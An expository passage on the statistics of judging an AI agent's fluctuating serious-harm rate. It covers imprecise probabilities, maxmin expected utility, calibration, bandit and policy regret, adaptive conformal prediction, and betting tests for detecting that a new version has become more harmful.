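Changes in the mix of tasks could explain the swings in the agent's harm rate. Suppose that in every period it does serious harm on 2.1% of database tasks and 0.1% of other tasks, and that database tasks are 10% of the work in one period and 40% in the next. The overall harm rates are then 0.003 and 0.009, as before. In the cumulative record, the share of database tasks swings between 20% and 30%, but the harm rate among database tasks settles at 0.021.

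That last figure, the share of database tasks that are harmful, can't be calculated accurately from the bounds alone. Harmful database tasks make up 0.0042 to 0.0063 of all tasks, and database tasks make up 0.20 to 0.30. Dividing the lowest harmful share by the highest database share gives 0.014, and dividing the highest by the lowest gives 0.0315. This range is far too wide because the two shares rise and fall together.

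The generalised Bayes rule avoids the error by dividing the two probabilities within each distribution in the set before taking the lowest and highest results. Here every distribution gives 0.021. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that the rule always gives the same result as counting the harms among database tasks, provided that the lower probability of a database task is above zero.

Counting works even without that condition, and they regard this as an advantage over Kolmogorov's theory. If only one database task ever occurs and it ends in harm, the conditional frequency of harm is 1. The benefit to an evaluator is doubtful, because the same problem arises with a coin tossed only once, whose frequency of heads must be 0 or 1 even if the coin is fair.

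Overall frequencies can also settle while the frequencies within one category of tasks do not. Suppose that half of all tasks involve databases in every period and that the overall harm rate is always 0.006, but that all the harms fall on database tasks in one period and on other tasks in the next. The cumulative harm rate among database tasks then swings between 0.004 and 0.008, on either side of the break-even rate.

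### From a set back to a sequence

Fröhlich and colleagues also prove a converse. If there are finitely many outcomes, for any coherent upper expectation there is a sequence that produces it. With three outcomes, each distribution is a point in a triangle, and the relative frequencies trace a path through it as trials accumulate. Extending the sequence with outcomes in suitable proportions moves the path towards any chosen point. They use this to take the path repeatedly around the edge of the required set of distributions, following the edge more closely each time. The edge is enough because a probability-weighted sum takes its highest and lowest values there.

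Later trials move the path less than earlier ones, so the number of trials per lap grows exponentially. In one illustration, two laps around a small figure of eight took 85,677 trials. The agent's doubling periods are a simple version of the same construction, in which the path goes back and forth along a line.

The converse gives a frequency meaning to a set of probabilities that began as someone's opinion. It does not show that the opinion is correct, because the matching sequence may be unrelated to the agent's record.

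Walley and the engineer Terrence Fine proposed a frequentist theory of upper and lower probabilities in 1982. Their theory mostly starts with a single trial, whose upper and lower probabilities describe its tendency, or propensity, to produce each outcome. They use these to derive upper and lower probabilities for an endless sequence of unlinked repetitions. Fröhlich and colleagues find the meaning of such a propensity unclear and start with the sequence instead, but they credit the 1982 paper with an earlier version of their conditional frequencies.

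In 1991, Adrian Papamarcou and Fine added von Mises's selection rules to the theory. They proved that, for any set of distributions on finitely many outcomes and any countable list of selection rules, some sequence has upper probabilities that match the set under every rule on the list. The frequencies in such a sequence never settle, and they swing over the same range whichever listed rule is applied. A modified form of von Mises's randomness axiom can therefore hold when his limit axiom fails. The agent with doubling periods is less random than such a sequence, because its harm rate settles when only the tasks from every second period are counted.

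### Six assumptions about preferences

Overlapping ranges alone do not determine which option is better. For example, the agent's range of 0.55 to 0.65 is centered on the older tool's 0.60. Ivanenko and Pasichnichenko rank such options using six assumptions about an evaluator's preferences between statistical regularities.

The assumptions use mixtures of a set P with a single distribution q. To mix them equally, the evaluator tosses a fair coin before each task and uses the option described by P on heads and the option described by q on tails. The equal mixture is the set of all distributions halfway between q and a member of P.

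| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The evaluator can compare any two sets, and her preferences are transitive |
| Continuity | If mixtures approach a limit and are all at least as good as some option, so is the limit; the same holds for "no better than" |
| Independence | Mixing two single distributions with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which is better |
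| Dominance | A single distribution is at least as good as q if all its outcomes are, and no better than q if none of its outcomes is better |
| Monotonicity | If every distribution in a set is at least as good as q, so is the set |
| Preference for stochastic risk | The evaluator would not refuse an even chance of exchanging a set for any one distribution in it |

Preferences satisfy all six exactly when there is a bounded utility u for each outcome such that the better set is always the one with the higher value of

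U(P) = min over p in P of (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ)

This rule is called maxmin expected utility because it selects the option with the highest minimum expected utility. When every set has one member, it reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule. The agent's minimum is 0.55, so someone using maxmin would keep the older tool.

Hu derives the claim that only frequencies matter, whereas Ivanenko and Pasichnichenko assume it. They define preferences on statistical regularities, so two records with the same limit points count as the same option.

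### The proof by repeated halving

The assumptions about single distributions give each one an expected utility in the usual way. The remaining step is to show that a set is exactly as good as its worst member. In the example, the worst member has a harm rate of 0.007.

The set is at least as good as a steady 0.007 by monotonicity, since every rate in it is 0.007 or lower. For the other direction, the evaluator considers an even chance of exchanging the set for a steady 0.007. Preference for stochastic risk implies that this mixture, with harm rates from 0.006 to 0.007, is at least as good as the original set. The mixture is also a set that contains 0.007, so the assumption applies again. The next mixture runs from 0.0065 to 0.007 and the one after that from 0.00675 to 0.007, and each is at least as good as the one before.

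After n steps, the original set has a weight of 1/2ⁿ. By continuity, a steady 0.007 is at least as good as the set. The set is also at least as good as a steady 0.007, so the two are equally good, and the set's value is the expected utility of its worst member.

The whole proof depends on the sixth assumption, which requires the evaluator to accept exchanging the set for its worst member. The assumption might be only a mild preference for predictable risks if she were exchanging the set for a typical member. Someone who values the set at 0.60 would refuse an even mixture with a steady 0.007, because she would value the mixture at only 0.575. To accept the assumption, she has to think stability is worth having even at the worst rate in the range.

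### Should the evaluator average instead?

In a footnote, Ivanenko and Pasichnichenko allow that some decision-makers may average a statistical regularity into a single distribution and calculate its expected utility. If the evaluator spreads her weight evenly over harm rates from 0.005 to 0.007, the average is 0.006 and the agent's expected utility is 0.60, the same as the older tool's. With slightly more weight on the lower rates, she would adopt the agent.

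She cannot get the weights from the record. The average of the cumulative rates over all tasks so far does not settle either, but alternates between about 0.0059 and 0.0061 at the ends of long periods. Any single set of weights is therefore her own addition to the frequencies, much like a degree of belief.

Maxmin does not require choosing weights, but it leaves out useful information. Suppose another agent's average utility kept returning to every value between 0.59 and 0.85. Maxmin would still rank the older tool higher, even if the agent's average fell below 0.60 only briefly in each cycle, because the set does not show how long the frequencies stay near each of its members.

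Caution makes more sense for someone who may have to stop at a bad moment. Compared with using the older tool throughout, an evaluator who uses the agent with doubling periods is 1,650 units of utility ahead after 31,000 tasks, 3,150 behind after 63,000 and 6,450 ahead after 127,000. If her company could review the project at any time, she could use the lower expectation to judge how bad the average might look in a long record.

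Fröhlich and colleagues defend the use of these bounds in a similar way. Ivanenko and Bertrand Munier had derived them in 2000 from axioms that include a "principle of guaranteed result". Fröhlich and colleagues find this principle mysterious and instead imagine someone who faces a gamble repeatedly and cares only about her long-run capital. She accepts the gamble without being paid to if her average loss does not keep returning to any positive value.

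By that test, she should not exchange the older tool for the agent, because her average loss from the exchange would keep returning to 0.05 per task. She should not exchange the agent for the older tool either, for the same reason, so she should keep whichever system she already has. Maxmin ranks the older tool higher whichever system she has, because the weak-order assumption requires a complete ranking and the sixth assumption bases that ranking on the worst case.

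### Objective and subjective sets

Maxmin expected utility is best known from a 1989 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In their theory, each decision-maker has their own set of probabilities, so two evaluators with the same data and utilities can reach different decisions without either being mistaken. Under their key axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one, because mixing can hedge, as it did for the two agents with opposite good periods.

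In Ivanenko and Pasichnichenko's theory, the sequence determines the set of probabilities, and only the utilities depend on the decision-maker. They also contrast their theory with work by Jean-Yves Jaffray, in which one probability is true but the decision-maker knows only that it lies in a certain set. The training run with two possible harm rates fits Jaffray's case, since more tests would show which rate the finished model has. With doubling periods, more tests would never identify one value between 0.005 and 0.007 as the true one, because the cumulative rate keeps returning to every value in that range.

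Evaluators would gain a considerable advantage from an objective set only if they could agree on how to count the trials, because the same log can produce different sets. Ivanenko's general theory covers what he calls sampling nets, in which the sample can start afresh at each point in time instead of growing by one trial. For instance, the evaluator can calculate a separate harm rate for each month. These rates have only two limit points, 0.003 and 0.009, so the agent's lower expectation is 0.45 instead of 0.55.

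The monthly set suits a customer who will use the agent for one month, since she will get an average of either 0.75 or 0.45. Both figures are outside the cumulative set's range of 0.55 to 0.65, and maxmin with that set is not cautious enough for her because her average could be as low as 0.45. Choosing between the two sets is another instance of the reference class problem.

Like Hu's theorem, maxmin with cumulative limit points also ignores any finite number of harms and any harms whose frequency tends to zero.

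### Options that respond to the swings

The comparison so far is between using the agent for every task and never using it. An evaluator who can tell good periods from bad ones could use the agent when its harm rate is 0.003 and the older tool otherwise. Her average would range from 0.65 to 0.70. If the swings come from the database tasks, she does better by sending those tasks to the older tool in every period, for an average between 0.775 and 0.80. Under maxmin, both plans rank above the older tool alone, but she can rank them only if she thinks of them and works out their ranges. She would not find them by looking at the agent's set of limit points, because it contains no information about the order or type of tasks.

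Maxmin can also give inconsistent rankings when new information arrives. Suppose a third of all tasks are translations and the rest are a shifting mixture of database and spreadsheet tasks, with the share of each swinging between zero and two thirds. Agent A succeeds only on translations and spreadsheets, and agent B only on databases and spreadsheets. Maxmin ranks B higher because B's success rate is always two thirds, while A's repeatedly falls to one third.

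Now suppose the evaluator learns, before assigning each task, whether it involves a spreadsheet. The agents are equally good at spreadsheet tasks. For the remaining tasks, A's success rate under the generalised Bayes rule is at least one third, since at least that share of them are translations. B's lowest rate is zero, because at times almost none of them involve databases. A therefore ranks higher under maxmin. If the evaluator follows this ranking, she will use A wherever the choice matters, and her overall success rate will repeatedly fall to one third. She would have done better to ignore the information and keep using B.

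Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel designed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 partly to avoid such reversals. It describes how an ideal AI system could learn and act in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. Each of the system's hypotheses is a set of probability distributions. The set can specify some features of the world and leave others open, and the system chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected utility. When it learns something, it keeps track of how well the plan would have done in the cases it has ruled out. In the example, it would weigh B's weakness on translations against its strength on spreadsheets, and would keep using B. The sets don't have to come from frequencies, so infra-Bayesianism does not depend on Ivanenko's limit points.

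### Estimating a set from a finite record

Fröhlich and colleagues acknowledge that a finite record does not determine the limit points of the frequencies. An evaluator with a record of 63,000 tasks therefore needs some further assumption before she can estimate how widely the frequencies will swing in the future.

Walley and Fine assumed that the same upper and lower probabilities govern every trial, independently of the others. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), a survey, describes their way of estimating the lower probability of an event A:

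estimate after n trials = the lowest value of rⱼ(A) for j from k(n) to n

Here rⱼ(A) is the relative frequency after j trials, and k(n) is a starting point that moves later as the record grows, so early chance variations drop out. Under Walley and Fine's assumption, the lower probability of a large error eventually becomes negligible compared with the lower probability of a small error.

When the evaluator starts at task 6,300 of the 63,000 tasks with doubling periods, the cumulative harm rate ranges from 0.0047 to 0.0070. The estimated range of average utility is about 0.55 to 0.66, close to the correct range. But if she starts at task 500, the lowest rate is 0.003. If she has only the first 1,000 tasks, she sees no swing. The estimate can only reflect swings that have already happened, and it is accurate here because the later swings repeat the earlier ones.

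Another method, by Fabio Cozman and Lonnie Chrisman, calculates relative frequencies under a list of selection rules and uses the lowest as the lower probability. It suits cases where the probability may vary from trial to trial within a fixed set. If the evaluator's list includes "take the database tasks" and "take the other tasks", the harm rates range from 0.001 to 0.021, and the agent's expected utility ranges from −0.15 to 0.85. A shorter list would give narrower ranges.

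Fröhlich and colleagues accept that connecting their theory with data requires selection rules or some other assumption about randomness. They suggest that the frequencies may keep swinging in the same way under every rule, as in Papamarcou and Fine's sequences, or may settle under each rule but at different values, as they do for database tasks and other tasks. An evaluator would much prefer the second possibility, because she could then find groups of tasks with reliable harm rates and decide about each group separately. Fröhlich and colleagues also cite Marco Cattaneo, who studied trials whose probabilities vary within limits and reached the bleaker conclusion that sets of probabilities "do not have a generally valid, clear empirical meaning".

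In their 2024 paper on data models, Fröhlich and Williamson distinguish change over time from imprecision at each moment. If there is only change, every task has a definite probability of harm, which varies over time. If there is only imprecision, the same set of probabilities describes every task, and nothing determines which probability in the set applies. They report a negative result about estimating from data how far overall frequencies will fail to settle, but they do not think it warrants pessimism.

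How an agent's harm probability varies affects what an evaluator can do. Suppose one agent's probability stays at 0.003 for months and then at 0.009 for months. Another's may be anywhere between 0.003 and 0.009 on each task, with no pattern that anyone can find. The evaluator can track the first agent's current rate and switch tools when it rises. A recent good run by the second agent doesn't help her predict its next task, but if its overall rate has stayed near 0.006 in many large samples, she may have better grounds for predicting the number of harms in the next large batch.

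## What can be guaranteed without assuming stable frequencies?

An evaluator has to assume something about how an agent's harm rate changes to estimate how widely it will vary. Some guarantees need no such assumption because they concern the evaluator's own forecasts, choices and tests rather than the agent's behaviour. They hold even if outcome frequencies never stabilise, but they are weaker than they first seem.

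### Calibration on selected trials

A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when she forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. In the 1980s the statistician Philip Dawid made this requirement stricter by borrowing von Mises's selection rules and letting them use the forecast for a trial as well as the outcomes of earlier trials. Belot (2013) points out in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* that each set of rules gives its own notion of calibration.

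Write y = 1 for a harm, y = 0 for any other outcome, and P for the forecast probability of harm. The forecasts are calibrated under a rule if, as the number of selected trials grows,

(average of y over the selected trials) − (average of P over the selected trials) → 0

If every forecast is the same number p, calibration on the selected subsequences means that the frequency of harm tends to p in each of them, as von Mises's axioms require. But the forecasts can also change. For the agent whose periods double in length, forecasts of 0.003 in good periods and 0.009 in bad ones can be calibrated even though the cumulative harm rate never settles.

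Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his criterion must eventually agree. He treated the agreed values as objective probabilities, relative to the forecaster's information. In the earlier example, someone who can see which tasks involve databases should forecast harm rates of 0.021 and 0.001, while someone who cannot should forecast 0.005 for every task. Dawid's probabilities do not require repeated trials of the same event, which is useful when an agent keeps changing.

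No fixed method of forecasting meets the criterion on every sequence. Oakes (1985) showed that for any such method, there is a process whose probabilities always differ from the forecasts. For example, the event might have a probability of 0.7 whenever the forecast is 0.2. Belot describes a simpler case, in which an opponent controls the weather and makes it snow on every day with a forecast below one half and on no other day. The forecaster can't correct for this by learning, because the opponent reacts to whatever she announces.

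### A forecaster who randomises

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around this result in their 1998 paper *Asymptotic Calibration* by having the forecaster draw each forecast at random. The opponent has to choose the weather without seeing the draw. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55. The opponent can still decide how often it snows, but he cannot make it snow more often after one forecast than after the other. If it snows on half the days, both forecasts are wrong by only 0.05. If it snows more often, she can move to a higher pair of forecasts.

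Foster and Vohra proved that a suitable random forecasting method is calibrated whatever weather occurs. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected their paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

Hart's own proof measures the error after T days by a calibration score:

K = sum over all forecasts d of (share of days with forecast d) × |frequency of rain on those days − d|

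The forecaster chooses from N evenly spaced forecasts. If she knew the opponent's strategy, she could announce each day's probability of rain, rounded to the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to the score, and chance would add at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is no more than 1/(2N) once T reaches N³. So for every strategy of the opponent, some reply then has an expected score of at most 1/N.

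Surprisingly, if there is a good reply to each strategy, then there is one method that works against all of them. This kind of inference does not always hold. As Hart says, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The inference holds here because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies when both players have finitely many options and can randomise.

The guarantee is weak for rare harms. Hart's bound requires 1,000 tasks to guarantee an expected error of at most 0.1, but an evaluator who always forecast 0.05 would stay within that error for any harm rate up to 0.15. A harm rate of 0.004 differs from the break-even rate of 0.006 by only 0.002, and guaranteeing an error that small requires 500³ tasks, or 125 million, under the same bound. Better methods might need fewer, but Hart cites a proof by Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant that no method can guarantee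 an error that shrinks as fast as 1/√T. The score is also an average over all forecasts, so a forecast that the evaluator rarely uses can be badly wrong.

Secrecy is another difficulty because customers may react to a published forecast, as in performative prediction. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) offers a weaker requirement, continuous calibration, which a forecaster can meet even if the outcome depends on the forecast she has just announced. Continuous calibration is enough for people whose response changes gradually with the forecast, but not for a customer who switches tools as soon as the forecast passes 0.006.

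### Using calibrated forecasts to choose

Calibration connects forecasts to expected utility without requiring a single long-run frequency. Suppose an evaluator forecasts a harm rate of 0.004 and a completion rate of 0.90 on some tasks scattered over several years. If both forecasts are calibrated, the agent's average utility on those tasks tends to 0.90 − 50 × 0.004 = 0.70, whatever happens on the others. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) makes the general point that suitably calibrated forecasts let a decision-maker accurately evaluate the average utility of each action. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) applies a calibration criterion to finite sets of predictions, so it doesn't need to appeal to an endless sequence.

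Two calibrated forecasters can differ greatly in usefulness. Dawid notes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that someone who always forecasts the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, but her forecasts are not necessarily good. In the database example, a single forecast of 0.005 and separate forecasts of 0.021 and 0.001 are both calibrated, but only the separate forecasts would lead an evaluator to send the database tasks to the older tool, which raises her average utility from 0.65 to 0.80.

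*Calibeating* (2022) explains the difference by splitting a forecaster's average squared error into a calibration score and refinement, which depends on how well she sorts days into groups with different frequencies. But a small change in squared error can matter to an evaluator. In the database example, separating the tasks lowers the error only from 0.00498 to 0.00491, because harms are rare in both groups, yet it raises her average utility by 0.15.

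### Calibration, regret and randomness

Regret is another way to judge forecasts or decisions on an arbitrary sequence. It measures how much worse they did than some alternative would have done. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that someone who always chooses the best action according to calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, for any bounded utilities. Calibration is not necessary for low regret, because *U-Calibration* (2023) constructs forecasts that give every such decision-maker low regret but are not calibrated.

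Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity*, relate calibration and regret through a betting game. A forecaster announces a probability P. A gambler can then choose any bet whose expected payoff under P is zero or less. If the gambler gets rich anyway, the forecasts were poor.

A calibration bet pays y − P, multiplied by a stake. If P is 0.4 and the stake is 1, the gambler gains 0.6 if the event happens and loses 0.4 if it does not. A regret bet compares the squared error of P with that of a rival forecast e:

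β × [(y − P)² − (y − e)²]

With e = 0.5 and β = 5, the gambler gains 0.55 or loses 0.45. With e = 0.42 and β = 25, he gains 0.59 or loses 0.41. As e approaches P and β grows, the regret bet gets as close as he likes to the calibration bet but never equals it. Derr and Williamson prove that the two kinds of bet are approximately equivalent for a wide range of forecasts, so a gambler who can expose a failure with one kind can also expose it with the other. Their proof does not show how to convert a calibration score into an amount of regret.

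The same game gives a definition of randomness. If no gambler with an allowed strategy gets rich, the forecasts fit the outcomes, and the outcomes are random relative to the forecasts. Derr and Williamson note that these two properties match exactly under von Mises's own definition of randomness. An agent's record can therefore be random relative to forecasts that change every week, even if it is far from being a collective.

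### Choosing between tools with low regret

The forecaster in Hart's proof sees the outcome after every forecast. An evaluator who gives a task to the older tool never learns what the agent would have done with it. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines whose payouts a player can discover only by playing. On each round t, the player chooses an option xₜ and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Her regret after T rounds is

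R(T) = [ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − min over x of [ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_T(x)]

where ℓₜ(x) is the loss from option x on round t. The second term is the total loss of the best single option in hindsight.

A standard method called EXP3 chooses among k options at random and gradually favours those with lower estimated losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote the bound on its expected regret:

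R(T) ≤ √(7Tk log k)

With two tools and 10,000 tasks, the bound on total regret is about 312, or 0.031 per task. The bound grows as the square root of T, so the regret per task tends to zero. This result requires no assumption about the losses beyond their range.

In the running example, utilities range from −50 to 1, so one unit of loss corresponds to 51 units of utility, and the bound after 10,000 tasks is about 1.6 units of utility per task. The agent and the older tool differ by only 0.10 when h is 0.004. The evaluator would need about ten million tasks to bring the bound down to 0.05. She may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is of little use until then.

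Low regret can also be a weak standard when the agent keeps changing. With doubling periods, someone who matches the better of the two tools overall can still do worse than someone who switches between them at the right times. Switching regret compares someone's results with those of the best sequence of options that changes at most S times. Typical bounds on it over T tasks grow roughly as √(ST), ignoring logarithms. Twenty doubling periods contain about a billion tasks and only 19 changes, so the bound per task is tiny. If the harm rate instead changed every 1,000 tasks, S would grow in proportion to T, and the bound per task would stop shrinking.

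### When the system reacts to the evaluator's choices

Ordinary regret compares the player's choices with alternatives while holding each option's losses fixed. This makes sense for weather forecasting, because the choice of forecaster does not affect the weather. It makes less sense if the evaluator's choice can change the losses, as when customers stop checking work after she adopts an agent, or attackers study whichever tool she uses most.

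Arora and colleagues show that low regret can be misleading. Suppose a player finds an option that, whenever chosen, causes every option to have a loss of 1 on the next round. If she keeps choosing it, her losses are as high as possible, but her regret stops growing because her choices make the recorded losses of all the alternatives equally high.

Policy regret compares her total loss with the loss she would have suffered if she had used another option from the start and the environment had reacted to that instead:

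policy regret = [ℓ₁(x₁) + ℓ₂(x₁, x₂) + … + ℓ_T(x₁, …, x_T)] − min over y of [ℓ₁(y) + ℓ₂(y, y) + … + ℓ_T(y, …, y)]

No method can keep policy regret low in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment where one particular first choice causes a loss of 1 on every later round, and any other first choice causes none. A player who makes the bad choice can never recover, but her ordinary regret is zero because all the options are equally bad on every later round.

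A guarantee is possible if the environment's response depends only on the last m choices. The player divides the rounds into batches, keeps the same option throughout each batch, and gives the learning method only the batch's average loss. If a batch is much longer than m, most of that average comes from rounds after the environment has adjusted to the option. With the best batch length, the policy regret of EXP3 grows as T^(2/3).

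Suppose customers decide how carefully to check based on the last ten tasks, and the evaluator has two tools and a million tasks. Batches of about 350 tasks give a policy regret bound of 0.087 per task, on the scale from 0 to 1. This is much weaker than the bound of 0.003 for ordinary regret, but policy regret is the more meaningful comparison. If one accident permanently changes what a regulator will allow, the environment's memory has no limit, and even this guarantee is unavailable.

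### Prediction sets with a controlled error rate

An evaluator may want a range instead of a single forecast for the number of hours a person will need to correct an agent's work, and may want that range to contain the true number 90% of the time. Conformal prediction makes the range wide enough to have covered about 90% of the errors in earlier predictions. This works if the trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it can fail after the agent is updated.

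Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after each outcome. Let α be the target error rate, αₜ the working error rate on round t, and eₜ equal 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it did not. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

With a target of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens later ranges. Each success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows them. For every sequence of outcomes,

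|share of misses in T rounds − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If the working rate starts at 0.1, the share of misses after 10,000 rounds must be between about 8.2% and 11.8%.

The proof first shows that the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the rate falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so it cannot miss and the rate rises again. If the rate goes above 1, the range is empty, so it must miss and the rate falls. The rate's net change over T rounds is γ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number, so that difference must stay small too.

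The guarantee therefore depends on allowing useless answers. Someone who answered "any number of hours" on nine tasks in ten, and gave an empty range on the tenth, would meet a 10% error target exactly. In practice the method can do much better. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A version with a fixed working rate failed clearly on four of the stocks, while the adaptive version stayed close to its target over two-year windows.

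Controlling the overall error rate doesn't control the rate of serious harm. If the prediction is a set of possible outcomes for a task, a method with a 10% target error rate could leave "serious harm" out of every set and still meet its target, since such harm occurs on only about 0.5% of tasks. The evaluator could lower the target to 0.4%, but with the same step size she would need about 200,000 tasks to guarantee an error rate within 0.1 percentage points of it.

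Forcing the average to be right can also make individual predictions worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, note that even perfect prediction sets miss by chance. Over 10,000 independent trials with a 10% error rate, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the count closer to 1,000 than this has to widen or narrow some ranges just to correct the running total. Gui and colleagues prove that the requirement need not slow learning if the permitted deviation in the error rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Any faster rate makes the predictions worse when the trials are in fact independent and unchanging. With a fixed step size, Gibbs and Candès's method keeps the deviation within a multiple of 1/T, which shrinks faster than 1/√T, and its ranges keep fluctuating even if the agent never changes.

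Later methods try to improve performance over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for short periods that adapt to the size of the change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises earlier predictions to adapt faster while keeping the long-run guarantee. Without extra assumptions, the short-term bounds imply nothing about the error rate at a particular moment.

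### Betting against a claimed harm rate

An evaluator who has already adopted an agent may mainly want to know whether it has become more dangerous. She can test this by betting, as in Ville's objection to collectives. Suppose the developer claims a harm rate of 0.004 and she worries that the rate is now 0.010. She starts with an imaginary capital of 1, multiplies it by 0.010/0.004 = 2.5 after each harm, and multiplies it by 0.990/0.996, or about 0.994, after any other outcome. If the developer is right, the bet is fair:

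0.004 × 2.5 + 0.996 × (0.990/0.996) = 0.010 + 0.990 = 1

Her expected capital then stays at 1. Since her capital can never be negative, the probability that it ever reaches C is at most 1/C. Bienvenu and Shen give this inequality for Ville's martingales. If she raises an alarm when her capital reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long she continues. She can check after every task and stop whenever she likes. Doing so would invalidate the rule of three and most other tests designed for a fixed number of trials.

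When the harm rate is 0.010, the logarithm of her capital grows by an average of

0.010 × log 2.5 + 0.990 × log(0.990/0.996) ≈ 0.0032

per task. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at this average rate her capital reaches 20 after roughly 940 tasks. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, assuming that the agent still completes 90% of its tasks. Individual runs can be much shorter or longer.

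| True harm rate | Tasks until the alarm | Serious harms by then | Utility lost compared with the older tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 2,240 | 18 | 224 |
| 0.010 | 940 | 9 | 188 |
| 0.020 | 240 | 5 | 169 |

At a rate of 0.006, her capital tends to shrink, so she will probably never raise an alarm, even though that is higher than the developer claimed. This does little damage in this example, because 0.006 is the break-even rate.

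An alarm means the record would have been unlikely if every task's probability of harm, given what had happened before, were at most 0.004. It does not mean the rate is 0.010, or that there is a 95% probability of a change. An alarm can occur even when the long-run rate has stayed at 0.004. In the earlier example of clustered harms, the overall rate was 0.004, but the chance of harm after a harm was 0.502. The 5% limit on false alarms does not apply to that agent, because the developer's claim is false for tasks that follow a harm.

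Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory, game-theoretic probability, on bets of this kind. The figure 0.004 becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the next task causes harm, and a gambler who becomes rich at such prices discredits them. Nobody has to assume that the tasks share a true probability or that any frequency settles. But someone still has to decide how rich the gambler must become, much as users of Cournot's principle have to decide which probabilities are small enough to neglect. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) reports that in 1777 the French naturalist Buffon counted an event as morally certain if its probability was 9,999 in 10,000. By an equally strict standard, the evaluator would wait until her capital reached 10,000. At a harm rate of 0.010, this would take about 2,900 tasks and 29 serious harms.

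The test becomes slow if the agent first behaves well for a long time. In the earlier drift example, the harm rate was 0.002 for 9,000 tasks and then rose to 0.010. By the time the rate rose, the evaluator's capital would typically have shrunk to less than one part in 10¹⁶, and would need about 12,800 more tasks to reach 20.

She can avoid most of this delay by splitting her initial capital among ten imaginary gamblers who start betting 1,000 tasks apart. Their combined capital obeys the same inequality, so the probability of a false alarm is still at most 5%. The last gambler starts just after the change with 0.1 and needs to multiply it by 200, which takes about 1,670 tasks and 17 harms.

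### Good averages and a bad next version

A new version could do serious harm on each of its first 20 tasks without breaking any of these guarantees. Suppose the old version did no serious harm in 10,000 tasks, and the evaluator forecast a harm rate of zero throughout. After the 20 harms, her average forecast is still within 0.002 of the frequency of harm. If she used the agent for every task, these harms add at most 20 to her ordinary regret, or about 0.002 per task on the scale from 0 to 1. Prediction sets with a target miss rate of 10% could miss all 20 harms and still meet their long-run bound.

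The betting test reacts fastest. If one of the gamblers had started with a full capital of 1 on the day of the release, his capital would be 15.6 after three harms in a row and 39 after four, so he would raise the alarm at the fourth. By then the harms would have reduced utility by 200 units. No choice of stakes would let him raise the alarm before the first harm without risking a false alarm when the new version is safe. The evaluator needs a reason to think that the new version resembles the old one to say anything about that first task.

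## What does a past record say about the next deployment?

A new version's first task is a single event, and von Mises held that single events have no probability. An insurer can know the death rate among 40-year-old men, but von Mises thought the phrase "probability of death" had no meaning for one man. A company that decides only once whether to release a model is also asking about a single event, which in his view has no probability.

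### One choice or many

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who also tied probability to frequencies, raised the difficulty in 1878. He imagined a man who must draw one card from either of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He should obviously choose the first pack, but he will draw only once, so he has no long run of draws to benefit from. Peirce concluded that a reasonable person has to care about everyone who faces such choices, since most of those who choose the first pack will do well. David Papineau (2008), answering a question about whether to play a dice game once, holds instead that the long run is irrelevant to whether a bet is rational.

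An evaluator with thousands of tasks can avoid the issue. If the agent in the running example has a harm rate of 0.004, its expected utility is 0.70 per task, compared with 0.60 for the older tool, and after about 2,900 independent tasks there is a 95% chance that the agent is ahead in total. Over short runs, the option with lower expected utility can be more likely to come out ahead. At a harm rate of 0.008, the older tool has the higher expected utility, but the agent still has about a two-in-three chance of doing better over 50 tasks, because it will probably do no harm in so few tasks.

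The economist Paul Samuelson doubted that a long run could justify a bet that someone would refuse on its own. He offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets, which together have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1-in-2,300 chance of an overall loss. In 1963 Samuelson proved that these preferences are inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. He would refuse the hundredth bet whatever the results of the first 99. The 99th is then effectively the last, so he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

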